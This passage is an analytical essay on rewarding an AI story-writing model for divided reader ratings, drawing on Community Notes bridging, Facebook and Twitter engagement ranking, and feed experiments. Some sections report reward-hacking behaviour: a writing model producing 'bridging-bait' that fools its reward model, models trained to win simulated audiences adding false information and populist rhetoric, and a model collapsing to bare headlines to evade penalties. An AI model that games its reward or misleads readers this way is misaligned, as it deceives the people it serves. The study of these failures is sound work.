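The example assumes that the developer already knows each reader's politics and taste, but an algorithm that uses only ratings lacks that information. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that the Community Notes method finds whatever divides its users most, which need not be left against right. With fiction, it could easily be taste, since Marco and colleagues' readers split into a mostly lay group and a mostly expert one. A bridging score based on that split would discount the support that an ambitious story gets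 from critics.

Adding a second axis doesn't settle which axis represents which kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) note that rotating both axes of a two-axis model leaves its predicted ratings unchanged. If the axes in the fiction example are rotated by 45 degrees, the first runs from readers who share the story's politics and like difficult prose to readers who do neither. The second separates readers who only share the politics from those who only like the prose. The first axis now accounts for 80% of the variance in both stories and the second for 20%, so the difference between the stories that the reward was supposed to detect has disappeared.

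The developer therefore needs information beyond the ratings. It could ask readers about their politics and reading habits. Goldberg and colleagues think self-identification would probably be accurate, though it raises concerns about privacy and misuse. Alternatively, the developer could have the panel rate some stories whose politics or difficulty is already clear. The panel must also include the mixed groups. If everyone who liked difficult prose also shared the stories' politics, and everyone else did neither, both F and G would receive only 10s and 2s, and no calculation could separate them.

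A convincing split can arise by chance. Andreou and Sirivianos randomly reshuffled the ratings in their Community Notes data and fitted two axes to the result. Each axis accounted for about half of the variance the two captured, although the data no longer contained any real viewpoints. A developer who interpreted such output as "half politics, half taste" would be mistaking noise for a real division. The better test is whether an axis helps predict ratings that weren't used to fit it.

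By that test, Community Notes has at least two real axes. Wojcik and colleagues used one because a second added little on their small dataset. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. In held-out tests, a second axis reduced prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They also estimated raters' positions from notes that weren't about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on both topics. The second axis improved these predictions too, so it seems to reflect something lasting about the raters. A developer of story-writing AI could run a similar test by learning readers' tastes from their ratings of detective fiction, then predicting how they rate ghost stories.

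They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, but both labels are inferred from the topics. X published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most, counting only notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. The existing system records the second group as less helpful, but not that one set of raters supports them. If a fiction model measured only politics, G would likewise look like an average story with some unexplained noise in its ratings.

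Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, are wary of adding axes because the algorithm might start bridging differences in "writing style, tone, or use of humor". Those differences would be distractions in a fact-checking system, but they are the ones a developer would most want to find for fiction. The warning is mildly encouraging because it suggests that ratings may contain such axes, although Selvam and colleagues do not measure them.

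During training, the reward model would also have to predict each new draft's politics and difficulty from the text. Selvam and colleagues trained a small network that predicted a note's viewpoint and shared appeal from its wording with moderate accuracy. But a note is only a sentence or two, while a short story may reveal its politics through irony or through what a narrator fails to notice.

### Measuring hostility directly

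Another approach is to keep the same axes and look at how people respond when they disagree. The offensive story C got five 1s, and the difficult story E got seven 2s. These scores look similar, but readers' comments on the two stories might differ.

Some evidence comes from Reddit discussions. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) built one model to predict whether a post is controversial and another to predict whether it will attract toxic replies, meaning insults, personal attacks, slurs and similar abuse.

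1. For controversy, they used 3,556 Wikipedia topics that at least ten people each had rated on whether the topic was likely to cause arguments. "Snow leopard" was uncontroversial and "Feminism" was controversial.
2. For toxicity, they collected about 1.4 million Reddit posts from 50 communities, with five to ten direct comments on each. An OpenAI moderation model scored the comments, and the average became the post's score for attracting toxicity.
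3. They trained a small language model on each dataset and applied both models to the Reddit posts.

The toxicity model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual scores on posts held back from training. The controversy model separated controversial posts from others well on a hand-labelled sample of 250, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The predicted scores for controversy and toxic replies had a rank correlation of 0.48, so posts often ranked high on one but not the other. If both scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the posts in the more controversial half would be in the lower half for toxic replies. Student loan forgiveness and marijuana were among the topics that caused arguments without much abuse. Abortion, race and the January 6 riot at the US Capitol tended to attract both.

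A post's language was a poor predictor of toxic replies. About 8% of posts were toxic and 53% attracted at least one toxic comment, but only 6% fell into both groups. A filter for offensive wording would therefore be a weak substitute for predicting how readers will respond to a story.

A developer could adapt this by rewarding division only when predicted hostility is low. That would again go some way beyond the evidence. The controversy model predicts arguments about a topic, not how widely readers' ratings of a story will differ. Reddit commenters are also unlikely to be typical of a story's readers.

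Among controversial posts, those with more questions, longer and more varied wording, and more hedges such as "perhaps" attracted less toxicity. The correlation with toxicity was −0.44 for questions and −0.16 for hedging. A writing model rewarded for avoiding toxic reactions might learn the same habits. They suit a debate, but fiction that hedged every hard sentence would soon be dull. Hostility also depends on the audience as much as the work. If a story with a gay hero attracts abuse from bigots, the reward would push the model away from gay heroes.

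### Whether bridging brings back the average

A plain bridging score seems to defeat the purpose of a variance reward, since it favours whatever different groups can all accept. In the fiction example, F and G both have a shared appeal of 6, which is their mean on this balanced panel, so both rank below A, which has 6.5. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly warn that diverse approval may reward shallow material such as cat memes. Community Notes also has safe subjects, such as scams, which almost everyone dislikes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but 6.7% of notes about immigration.

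Supporters can reply that the reward can include more than shared appeal. The selective reward also gives credit for division over taste, which is why G beats A. A developer can also apply the bridging test only to a story's admirers. Under an upper-tail reward, the ambitious story B and the offensive story D tie. The test would favour B if its three admirers usually disagree about politics and D's three share a political cause. The difficult story E could also pass if its three admirers came from different political camps.

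This seems the most useful application of bridging to fiction, because it requires agreement across political groups without requiring everyone to agree. It needs a larger panel, though. If readers divide evenly into two camps and politics doesn't affect who likes a story, three admirers will still all come from the same camp a quarter of the time.

### What would happen to satire

Satire and protest fiction often divide readers by politics on purpose. F could be a vicious lampoon of a government that its opponents admire and its supporters hate. The selective reward gives F 7 points and G 9, so training would favour difficult prose over political anger. If the developer also subtracted the political spread, F would fall to 4. Guo and colleagues complained that image models turn protest into something polished, and this reward could do the same to stories.

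Full bridging would be even harsher. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 0.45% of notes that divided raters politically but not on the second axis. They also summarise a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the system does too little about polarising posts around elections. Such caution is defensible in fact-checking, because a partisan correction may persuade nobody, but satire can be good without persuading its target.

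The defence of the selective reward is that declining to reward political division is different from punishing it. Under a mean-preference reward, F loses to A by 6 to 6.5. With the bonus for taste, F ties or beats A. A well-made satire would gain more, because readers who cared about the writing would raise its score on the taste axis. So satire would do no worse than it does now, as long as the developer did not subtract the political spread, though it would still lose ground to other kinds of divisive fiction.

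Bridging can also miss offence altogether. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Both sides could approve of a story that mocks that minority. The panel might include too few members of the minority for their reactions to form a separate axis of disagreement, in which case separating politics from taste would not help them.

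### Who decides which divisions count

All of this depends on judging which disagreements are legitimate reasons to reward a story. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how a system should distinguish deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. They also report the argument that even destructive conflict may drive social change, so reducing it could protect an unjust arrangement. In literature, people also dispute the line between style and politics. Readers who object to a novel written in dialect may be objecting to its prose, to the people who speak that way, or to both.

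A defender could answer that every reward contains such a choice. A plain average favours whichever readers make up most of the panel, and a variance reward gives as much credit for insulting a reader as for enthralling one. Naming the axes at least lets outsiders see the choice and argue with it. That is reasonable, but the developer would still be making literary judgments for everyone who uses the model. The developer could instead let users choose the axes, which would make the system more like a separate reward for each reader.

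The most active raters may also determine which disagreements the axes capture, without anyone intending it. On Community Notes, the most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings, so their disagreements strongly influence the axes. A developer with a paid panel can avoid this by giving each reader a similar number of stories.

### Too few ratings and false agreement

Community Notes also shows how hard it is to collect enough evidence of shared approval. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes. Among 529,847 notes that were still waiting and had passed every core test except the one for shared appeal, 33.7% had good enough ratings but too few of them.

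The cause is the penalty on large numbers, which has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If real ratings point to a shared appeal of 0.6, the note's score after k ratings is

0.6 × k / (k + 9)

With ten ratings, the note scores 0.32 and has to wait. With 20, it scores 0.41 and passes, although opinion of it hasn't changed. The penalty protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky ratings, but many notes never get the extra ratings. Of the older notes in this position, 44.3% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

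A similar penalty in a fiction reward would count against strange stories with few readers, the ones the reward was meant to help. A developer can pay for more readings, but the cost grows quickly because the system needs many ratings per story to estimate how it divides people, and many per reader to estimate that reader's politics and taste.

Agreement across viewpoints can also be faked. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's team, found that coordinated accounts could make a note appear to have support from people who disagree. In simulations, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the publication threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The simulations covered only the core algorithm, without X's other protections, and X has since added another.

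Fake accounts are less of a threat to a developer who recruits readers directly. The writing model is the greater risk because it would be trained on predicted reactions and could produce text that the reward model wrongly predicts both camps will admire. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. In fiction, it might be a story with one sympathetic character from each political party and a dense first page.

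## Does the comparison with social media feeds hold?

Most large social networks rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares, so an angry reply helps a post just as an admiring one does. A variance reward also gives credit for hostile reactions, so critics can point to feeds as a trial of the idea on billions of people. One large difference is that a feed chooses among posts people have already written, whereas a reward changes how the AI writes.

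### How Facebook counted anger

In 2016 Facebook let people respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". From 2017 its ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes, according to internal documents reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company theorized that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

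Facebook had not singled out anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that thought the coverage unfair, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the rankings overall. That is a good defence against the charge that Facebook set out to promote rage. But an individual post could still climb by making people angry, because the formula did not deduct points when somebody hated a post.

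The four imaginary stories from earlier show how close this comes to a variance reward. Suppose their ten readers see them in a feed. Readers who would rate a story 9 or 10 press "love", those who would rate it 7 or 8 press "like", those who would rate it 1 or 2 press "angry", and the rest scroll past.

| Story | Points if "angry" counts 5 | Points if "angry" counts 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, competent | 5 | 5 |
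| B, ambitious | 21 | 21 |
| C, offensive | 30 | 5 |
| D, offensive, with a devoted faction | 50 | 15 |

When anger is worth five points, the order is D, C, B, A, the same as under a reward for variance alone. The jibe that turned two of B's 3s into 1s would also raise B's score here, from 21 points to 31.

The two measures give different results when readers agree. A story that all ten readers love would earn 50 points in the feed, and so would a story that all ten hate, but both have a variance of zero. Rewarding variance alone is therefore less likely than rewarding engagement to encourage work that everybody hates, but also less likely to encourage work that everybody loves. Adding the mean to the reward fixes the second problem, at least while λ, the weight on the spread, is small.

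Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero. In the table, that puts B first and leaves C level with the competent story, much as an upper-tail reward does by ignoring the lowest ratings. According to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short commentary on the *Post*'s report, the change had no effect on engagement. But "angry" was the least used reaction, so removing it could hardly have changed the total much, and furious comments still counted as comments. The result is therefore weak evidence that a system can stop rewarding hostility without losing engagement.

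### What engagement ranking selects

The best direct test of what a feed promotes was run on Twitter before it became X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Comparing the two lists helps to separate the algorithm's effect from the participants' own choices about whom to follow.

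The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents or allies, both by a modest 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, and we picked one tweet at random from each feed, the algorithm's would be the more partisan about 57% of the time. Anger rose more, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. After reading the algorithm's choices, people also felt slightly worse about their political opponents.

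Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its choices of political tweets less (by 0.18). Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, even though this study found that they wanted its political tweets less.

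This gap between clicks and opinions is a weaker defence of a variance reward than it seems. A feed rewards hostility partly because it records a fascinated click and a disgusted one in the same way. A rating from 1 to 10 distinguishes the two reactions, but a variance reward still counts a 1 in the story's favour.

Ranking tweets by what people say they want doesn't remove all the hostility either. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's timeline. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have offered more civil alternatives.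 In another version, they broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity, which reduced the hostile material without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side.

People who oppose a group can therefore give high marks to an attack on it, even when they stop to think about what they want. On a mixed panel of fiction readers, members of that group would give the attack low marks, and the high and low marks together would widen the spread.

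Researchers disagree on how much more engagement hostility attracts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including a field experiment on toxicity, in which toxic, moralising or hostile posts drew more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues' comparison was an exploratory side analysis, so it is weak evidence that hostility doesn't increase engagement, but it does suggest that some of the apparent preference for hostility is a preference for politics.

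### The readers who react most

Ranking by engagement also gives some readers more votes than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to test the effects of this. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one, then said whether they would like it, share it, both or neither.

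In an initial experiment with 432 people, about half of those with strong views on either side said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. The main experiment had 1,534 people and two rankings that updated after every visitor:

- The neutral ranking counted clicks only, and everybody saw the same list.
- The engagement ranking counted a click followed by a like or share 101 times as much as a click alone. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each saw a list shaped only by people like themselves.

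Under the neutral ranking, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10, while far-right articles sank to 7.7. Under the engagement ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist ones. People with strong views pushed those articles up the list, and more moderate people then clicked on whatever was near the top.

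The neutral ranking behaved rather like a mean-preference reward, since it lifted the articles that the widest range of readers would accept. The engagement ranking countered that sameness by promoting extremes. However, D'Ignazi and colleagues combined personal lists with extra credit for likes and shares, and in their simulations the personal lists increased polarization more. A variance reward uses one shared panel, so it lacks the stronger cause. The result is more worrying for the proposal to write for one reader at a time, because its stories could drift towards what the most enthusiastic people of each type prefer.

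A rating panel gives each reader one mark per story, which removes the advantage of people who react to everything. The variance formula restores part of that advantage to readers who give extreme marks, because it squares each reader's distance from the mean. The ambitious story B had three 10s and two 3s, and those five readers account for about 72% of its variance. A reader who habitually gives 1s and 10s would have far more influence than one who stays near the middle of the scale. A developer could reduce this by subtracting each reader's usual rating and dividing by their usual spread, so that a 10 from a generous reader counts for less than a 10 from a severe one.

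### Whether feeds change the people who read them

Much of the public argument about feeds concerns how they affect readers. Researchers usually measure affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters, by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100.

Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, they did not change the feeds. For the next seven, a browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

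- People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did.
- People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more anger, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

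Stray and colleagues tested a wider set of changes for much longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either the ordinary rankings or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives had a very small effect, reducing a combined measure of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowing the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the five clearly reduced polarization on their own. One inserted news from reliable outlets with a range of political views, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage.

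Promoting constructive posts without demoting the outrage did not clearly reduce polarization. Neither did replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, which is close to what a bridging score favours. The experiment was too small to show that any of the five changes worked better than another, so the results only weakly suggest that rewarding good material works better when bad material is also penalized. The inserted news reduced polarization without any such penalty.

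Earlier and larger experiments found no such effect. Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, cut reshared posts, reduced material from like-minded sources and removed political advertising. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the Meta experiments changed the wrong things. A chronological feed can still be full of insults, and showing people more posts from the other side may only expose them to more insults.

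That explanation is reasonable, though it was offered after the results were known. Together, the experiments suggest that changing a feed has at most a small effect on party hostility over days to months. The changes that had a clear effect were moving hostile posts up or down the feed and adding reliable news.

These findings matter less for a writing model than for politics. The null results show that altering a feed didn't change people's attitudes, not that the feed's choices were harmless or well judged. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that the same experiments strongly changed what people saw and reacted to. A reward could fill a model's stories with insults without making readers dislike anybody more. Critics of a variance reward also shouldn't rely on evidence that feeds polarize the public, because their claim is about the writing.

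The experiments are more useful for testing whether engagement depends on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, whether they added hostile posts or removed them. In the six-month experiment, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. A calmer feed therefore sometimes has drawbacks, but they seem small.

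A reward for divided reactions could be harder to fix than a social media feed. People also engage with posts they enjoy, so a feed can drop hostile posts and still have plenty to show. If a developer stops rewarding hostile disagreement, only differences of taste are left to reward, and the developer first has to find a way to tell the two apart.

### Whether rewards change what people write

A feed can also change what people post, by teaching them what gets a response. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues followed Twitter users over time and found that people whose outraged posts drew more likes and shares tended to express more outrage later. Their experiments with a simulated feed, where they controlled the feedback, supported the same conclusion.

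This kind of learning would make studies like the one by Milli and colleagues understate the effect of ranking. If writers have already adapted to the algorithm, the chronological list contains their adapted posts too, and comparing it with the ranked list misses the change. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility. The Meta experiments couldn't detect it either, because they changed the feeds of some users while everyone else kept posting under the old incentives.

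People have reasons other than reactions for what they post, such as their reputation and conscience. In reinforcement learning, a language model is trained with a reward, and usually a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour, so the pressure on its writing is more direct.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and gave them three jobs: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news articles. For the social media job, training worked as follows:

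1. The model read a news article and wrote two posts about it.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities. Each reader commented on both posts and chose one.
3. The researchers kept the post that most readers chose and trained the model to write more like it.
4. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the writing for harmful content. The table shows the share of texts it flagged before training and after the version of training with comments.

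| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information in news posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement in news posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| False information in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

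In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in false information on social media. This figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by about two posts in every hundred, although simulated readers preferred its new posts to its old ones in 52.4% of comparisons. Some of the false statements were also minor. For example, one trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

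The populist rhetoric is closer to provocation. Before training, one message called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, the message warned of an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". Populist rhetoric increased by only two or three messages in every hundred, but this was one of the more consistent results. When El and Zou repeated the work with readers defined by age, income and other demographic details, populism and misleading sales claims rose again. False information in campaigns did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement in news posts fell slightly.

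This experiment rewarded the model for posts that the majority chose, which is closer to rewarding average preference than to rewarding division. A post that half the audience detested would usually have lost. The result is evidence against the assumption that pleasing most people keeps a model honest, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the model were rewarded for alienating readers.

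El and Zou's votes couldn't have supplied a variance reward anyway, because a vote between two posts always gives both the same variance. Suppose 12 of the 20 readers choose one post and 8 choose the other. If a vote for a post counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for both. A developer would need ratings, or votes that compare each text with many others.

### Writing the same news more divisively

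Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) come nearer to the question in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, because they measured how divisive the writing became. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 on how well they would hold a reader's attention and on how politically divisive they were. A sample of human ratings agreed fairly well with these scores. Articles that scored one point higher for engagement scored about one point higher for polarization, even among articles with the same mix of topics. The connection therefore comes partly from how journalists write, not only from the topics they cover.

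The researchers then trained a Llama model to rewrite articles. GPT-4o-mini had produced a more engaging and a less engaging version of each article, and they trained the Llama model to favour the more engaging one. They trained a second model on similar pairs, but also to favour less polarizing text. Google's Gemini scored the models' rewrites of 983 articles that neither had seen in training.

| Training goal | Change in engagement | Change in polarization |
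|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and low polarization | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The first model became more divisive, though nobody asked it to, because the examples of engaging writing were also more divisive. The second model avoided more than half of the increase in divisiveness and lost about a sixth of the gain in engagement. According to Cheng and colleagues, it did this by changing features such as provocative language, which strongly affect polarization but have less effect on engagement.

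This supports part of the critics' case. A model trained to attract attention easily added provocative language, and the articles lost little when the second model used less of it. But the remedy works poorly for a variance reward. Cheng and colleagues could raise one number while holding down the other because the two were separate. A variance reward favors division itself, so subtracting division cancels the reward, unless the developer subtracts only political division and keeps disagreement over taste.

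The results have limits even for news. When the researchers gave low polarization more weight, engagement fell faster than polarization did. They also had a language model judge how engaging each article was, rather than measuring readers' clicks.

### When engagement rewards fail to provoke

Some attempts to train on engagement have gone wrong in a more mundane way. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) to write posts for the social network Bluesky. They scored real posts by giving nine points for a repost, four for a reply and one for a like, then subtracted each author's usual score so that famous accounts had no advantage. They rewarded the model for drafts that resembled successful posts.

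For about 80 training steps, the model wrote varied posts. By about step 100, all eight of its drafts for an article were the same bare headline followed by a link. Krishnan and Evans had added penalties for repetition and for copying the prompt, which could total more than the reward a draft was likely to get, and the headline and link avoided them. Once every draft in a group is identical, a method such as GRPO has no differences to learn from, so training no longer moved the model away from this output.

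Replies counted for four points however angry they were, yet the model became boring instead of provocative. This was only a prototype with a tiny model, which never received real reactions to its own posts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any reward based on engagement leads to outrage. A model trained on a variance reward with heavy penalties for offence might become boring too.

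A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026), analysed seven million posts by about 32,000 language model agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human members. Of the 9,813 agents that had posted something toxic at least once, 80% received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic ones. Agents with a toxic post also received somewhat more engagement overall than agents without one.

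For most of these agents, then, toxicity didn't bring more engagement. But reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring drafts over the typical ones, so it would reinforce posts like those of the 20% for whom it did. Some of those agents may just have been lucky, since an agent with a single toxic post has a toxic average based on that post alone. Nobody trained the agents on their engagement, and an audience of language models may respond to different things from a human one. Engagement also included views, along with likes and comments, so it measured attention more than approval or division.

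### Where the comparison weakens

People often click before they have read anything past the headline, while an invited rater reads the whole story and then gives one mark. The rater can give credit for a shocking first paragraph that turns out to serve the ending, and the shock has time to fade if it doesn't. This should make ratings a better guide than clicks, though careful attention doesn't make them fully reliable. The students who found randomly titled images more profound were giving considered ratings, and the Twitter users who wanted to keep attacks on their opponents had stopped to answer a question about each tweet.

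For most of the training, the scores also come from a reward model rather than a careful reader. Automatic scorers have rated toxic jokes as funnier than harmless ones, so a panel of thoughtful people at the start doesn't guarantee that later scores will reflect the same care.

Difficult fiction also does better under a variance reward than it would in a feed. In a feed, the seven readers who found the difficult story E unreadable would probably scroll on without pressing anything, so E would earn only the 15 points from its three admirers. The offensive story D, with its seven angry readers, would still earn 50. On a panel, all seven have to give a mark, and E's variance is 13.4 compared with D's 17.0. D still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin, because a variance reward treats a low mark the same whether it comes from anger, bafflement or boredom, while a feed rewards only the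 kinds of dislike that make people respond.

The comparison also calls for caution because most of the feed experiments measured partisanship, party hostility or the slant of news. A model that writes ghost stories has less opportunity to exploit readers' party loyalties. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics, and about a third of the posts their participants saw were political. D'Ignazi and colleagues used only contentious subjects such as immigration and vaccination, and they expect weaker effects where the gap in activity between people with strong views and others is smaller. Milli and colleagues found that people were less keen on the algorithm's choices only when the tweets were political.

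Rewarding variance in readers' reactions could still bring divisive topics into stories. The reward doesn't require the provocation to suit the subject, so a ghost story with a political argument about immigration might divide a panel more than a frightening one. The evidence from *The New York Times* also suggests that wording can make a text more divisive even when the topic stays the same. But news readers have already chosen sides before they read an article, and no comparable study has measured how much a change of wording can divide the readers of a short story.

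A developer could also give up most of these advantages later. Panels of invited readers are slow and expensive, while an app that writes stories can record at no extra cost which ones people share, reply to or keep reading. A company that switched from a panel to those signals would no longer know whether a reader had shared a story out of admiration or disgust. It would then have to decide how many points to give for anger, as Facebook once did, but its system could also write the next post.

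## Can offence be told apart from artistic ambition?

Most safeguards against rewarding provocation need information that ratings don't contain. To reward the difficult story E without rewarding the offensive story C, a developer needs other evidence, such as a later rating, readers' explanations or an automatic check for abuse. That evidence also has to be practical to collect in large amounts, because training takes so many judgments.

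### A second look

Rating a work a second time would reveal little about its quality if liking simply grows with familiarity. This complicates the common belief that good art survives repeated viewing and shock doesn't. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them several times, even without remembering them, which is called the mere exposure effect. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophy paper, describes how the psychologist James Cutting used the effect on a class of students. Over 21 meetings, he showed them 51 pairs of Impressionist paintings for about two seconds each. The less famous painting in each pair appeared four times and the more famous one appeared once. At the end, the students chose the more famous painting only 48% of the time.

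In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that tested whether quality matters too. They used 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom many critics despise, and 12 by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. One group of students saw some of the paintings repeatedly during a term, while a control group saw each painting once, for six seconds. The students then rated how much they liked the paintings on a scale from 1 to 10.

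| Painter | Average liking, control group | Average liking after repeated viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

A developer who relied on first impressions would have favoured Kinkade over Millais, but waiting would have reversed that preference. Matthew Kieran, the philosopher who argued that immorality can improve a work, helped run the experiment. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, he takes the result to mean that quality matters as well as familiarity.

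The evidence is less decisive than that, because the fall for Kinkade was statistically significant but the rise for Millais wasn't. The researchers also found no significant interaction, so they couldn't show that repetition affected responses to the two painters differently. Among the students who had repeated viewings, both artists' paintings did worse if seen five times than if seen once, though again only the Kinkade result was significant. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* adds that the researchers decided in advance which painter was bad, and that the control group disagreed with them.

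In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art. But he points out that one painter can't represent all bad art, and says a proper test needs at least two good and two bad artists from the same period. Nobody seems to have published a replication with that design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) also notes recent work that describes the evidence for the mere exposure effect itself as mixed.

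A more basic problem with applying the result to offence is that the experiment didn't test shocking art. Kinkade painted glowing cottages, and people who dislike him call him sentimental. The experiment therefore suggests that the appeal of sweetness fades, which supports critics of kitsch. The nearest evidence on shock is an anecdote. While choosing pictures for a follow-up, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's crude, transgressive paintings as examples of bad art. They dropped the paintings after coming to like them, reasoning that bad ones should have become less likeable. If they chose all their pictures this way, the follow-up would almost certainly confirm their theory.

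### What a delayed rating would catch

Asking readers to reread a story after a month and rate it again seems better suited to catching gimmicks than offence. A twist ending would probably lose points because the surprise would be gone. Many good jokes and detective stories would lose points too. But an insult might provoke readers just as much the second time, because the people it targets would still have reason to resent it.

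The developer would also have to reward the later rating itself rather than the improvement over the first one, because rewarding improvement would teach the model to make a bad first impression.

A reward model could learn to predict delayed ratings from those already collected, so training wouldn't have to pause for a month after every draft. But each new set would take a month to collect, and by then the AI might be writing quite differently. Some readers also wouldn't return, which could distort the mean. Story D, the offensive one with three devoted readers, had a mean of 3.7. If all three came back but only one of the seven people who hated it did, its mean would rise to 7.75 without anybody changing their mind.

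### Whether reflection helps difficult work

A developer could save time by asking people to think harder about a work straight away. Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015), in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, tested the effect of such thinking with ten portraits. Five, by painters such as Leonardo da Vinci and Manet, were easy to take in, and five, by painters such as Picasso and Georg Baselitz, were more challenging. The 48 participants rated the portraits, and then half judged each portrait on 20 scales. The other half looked at each portrait 20 times, for a similar total time, without judging it. Everyone then rated the portraits again.

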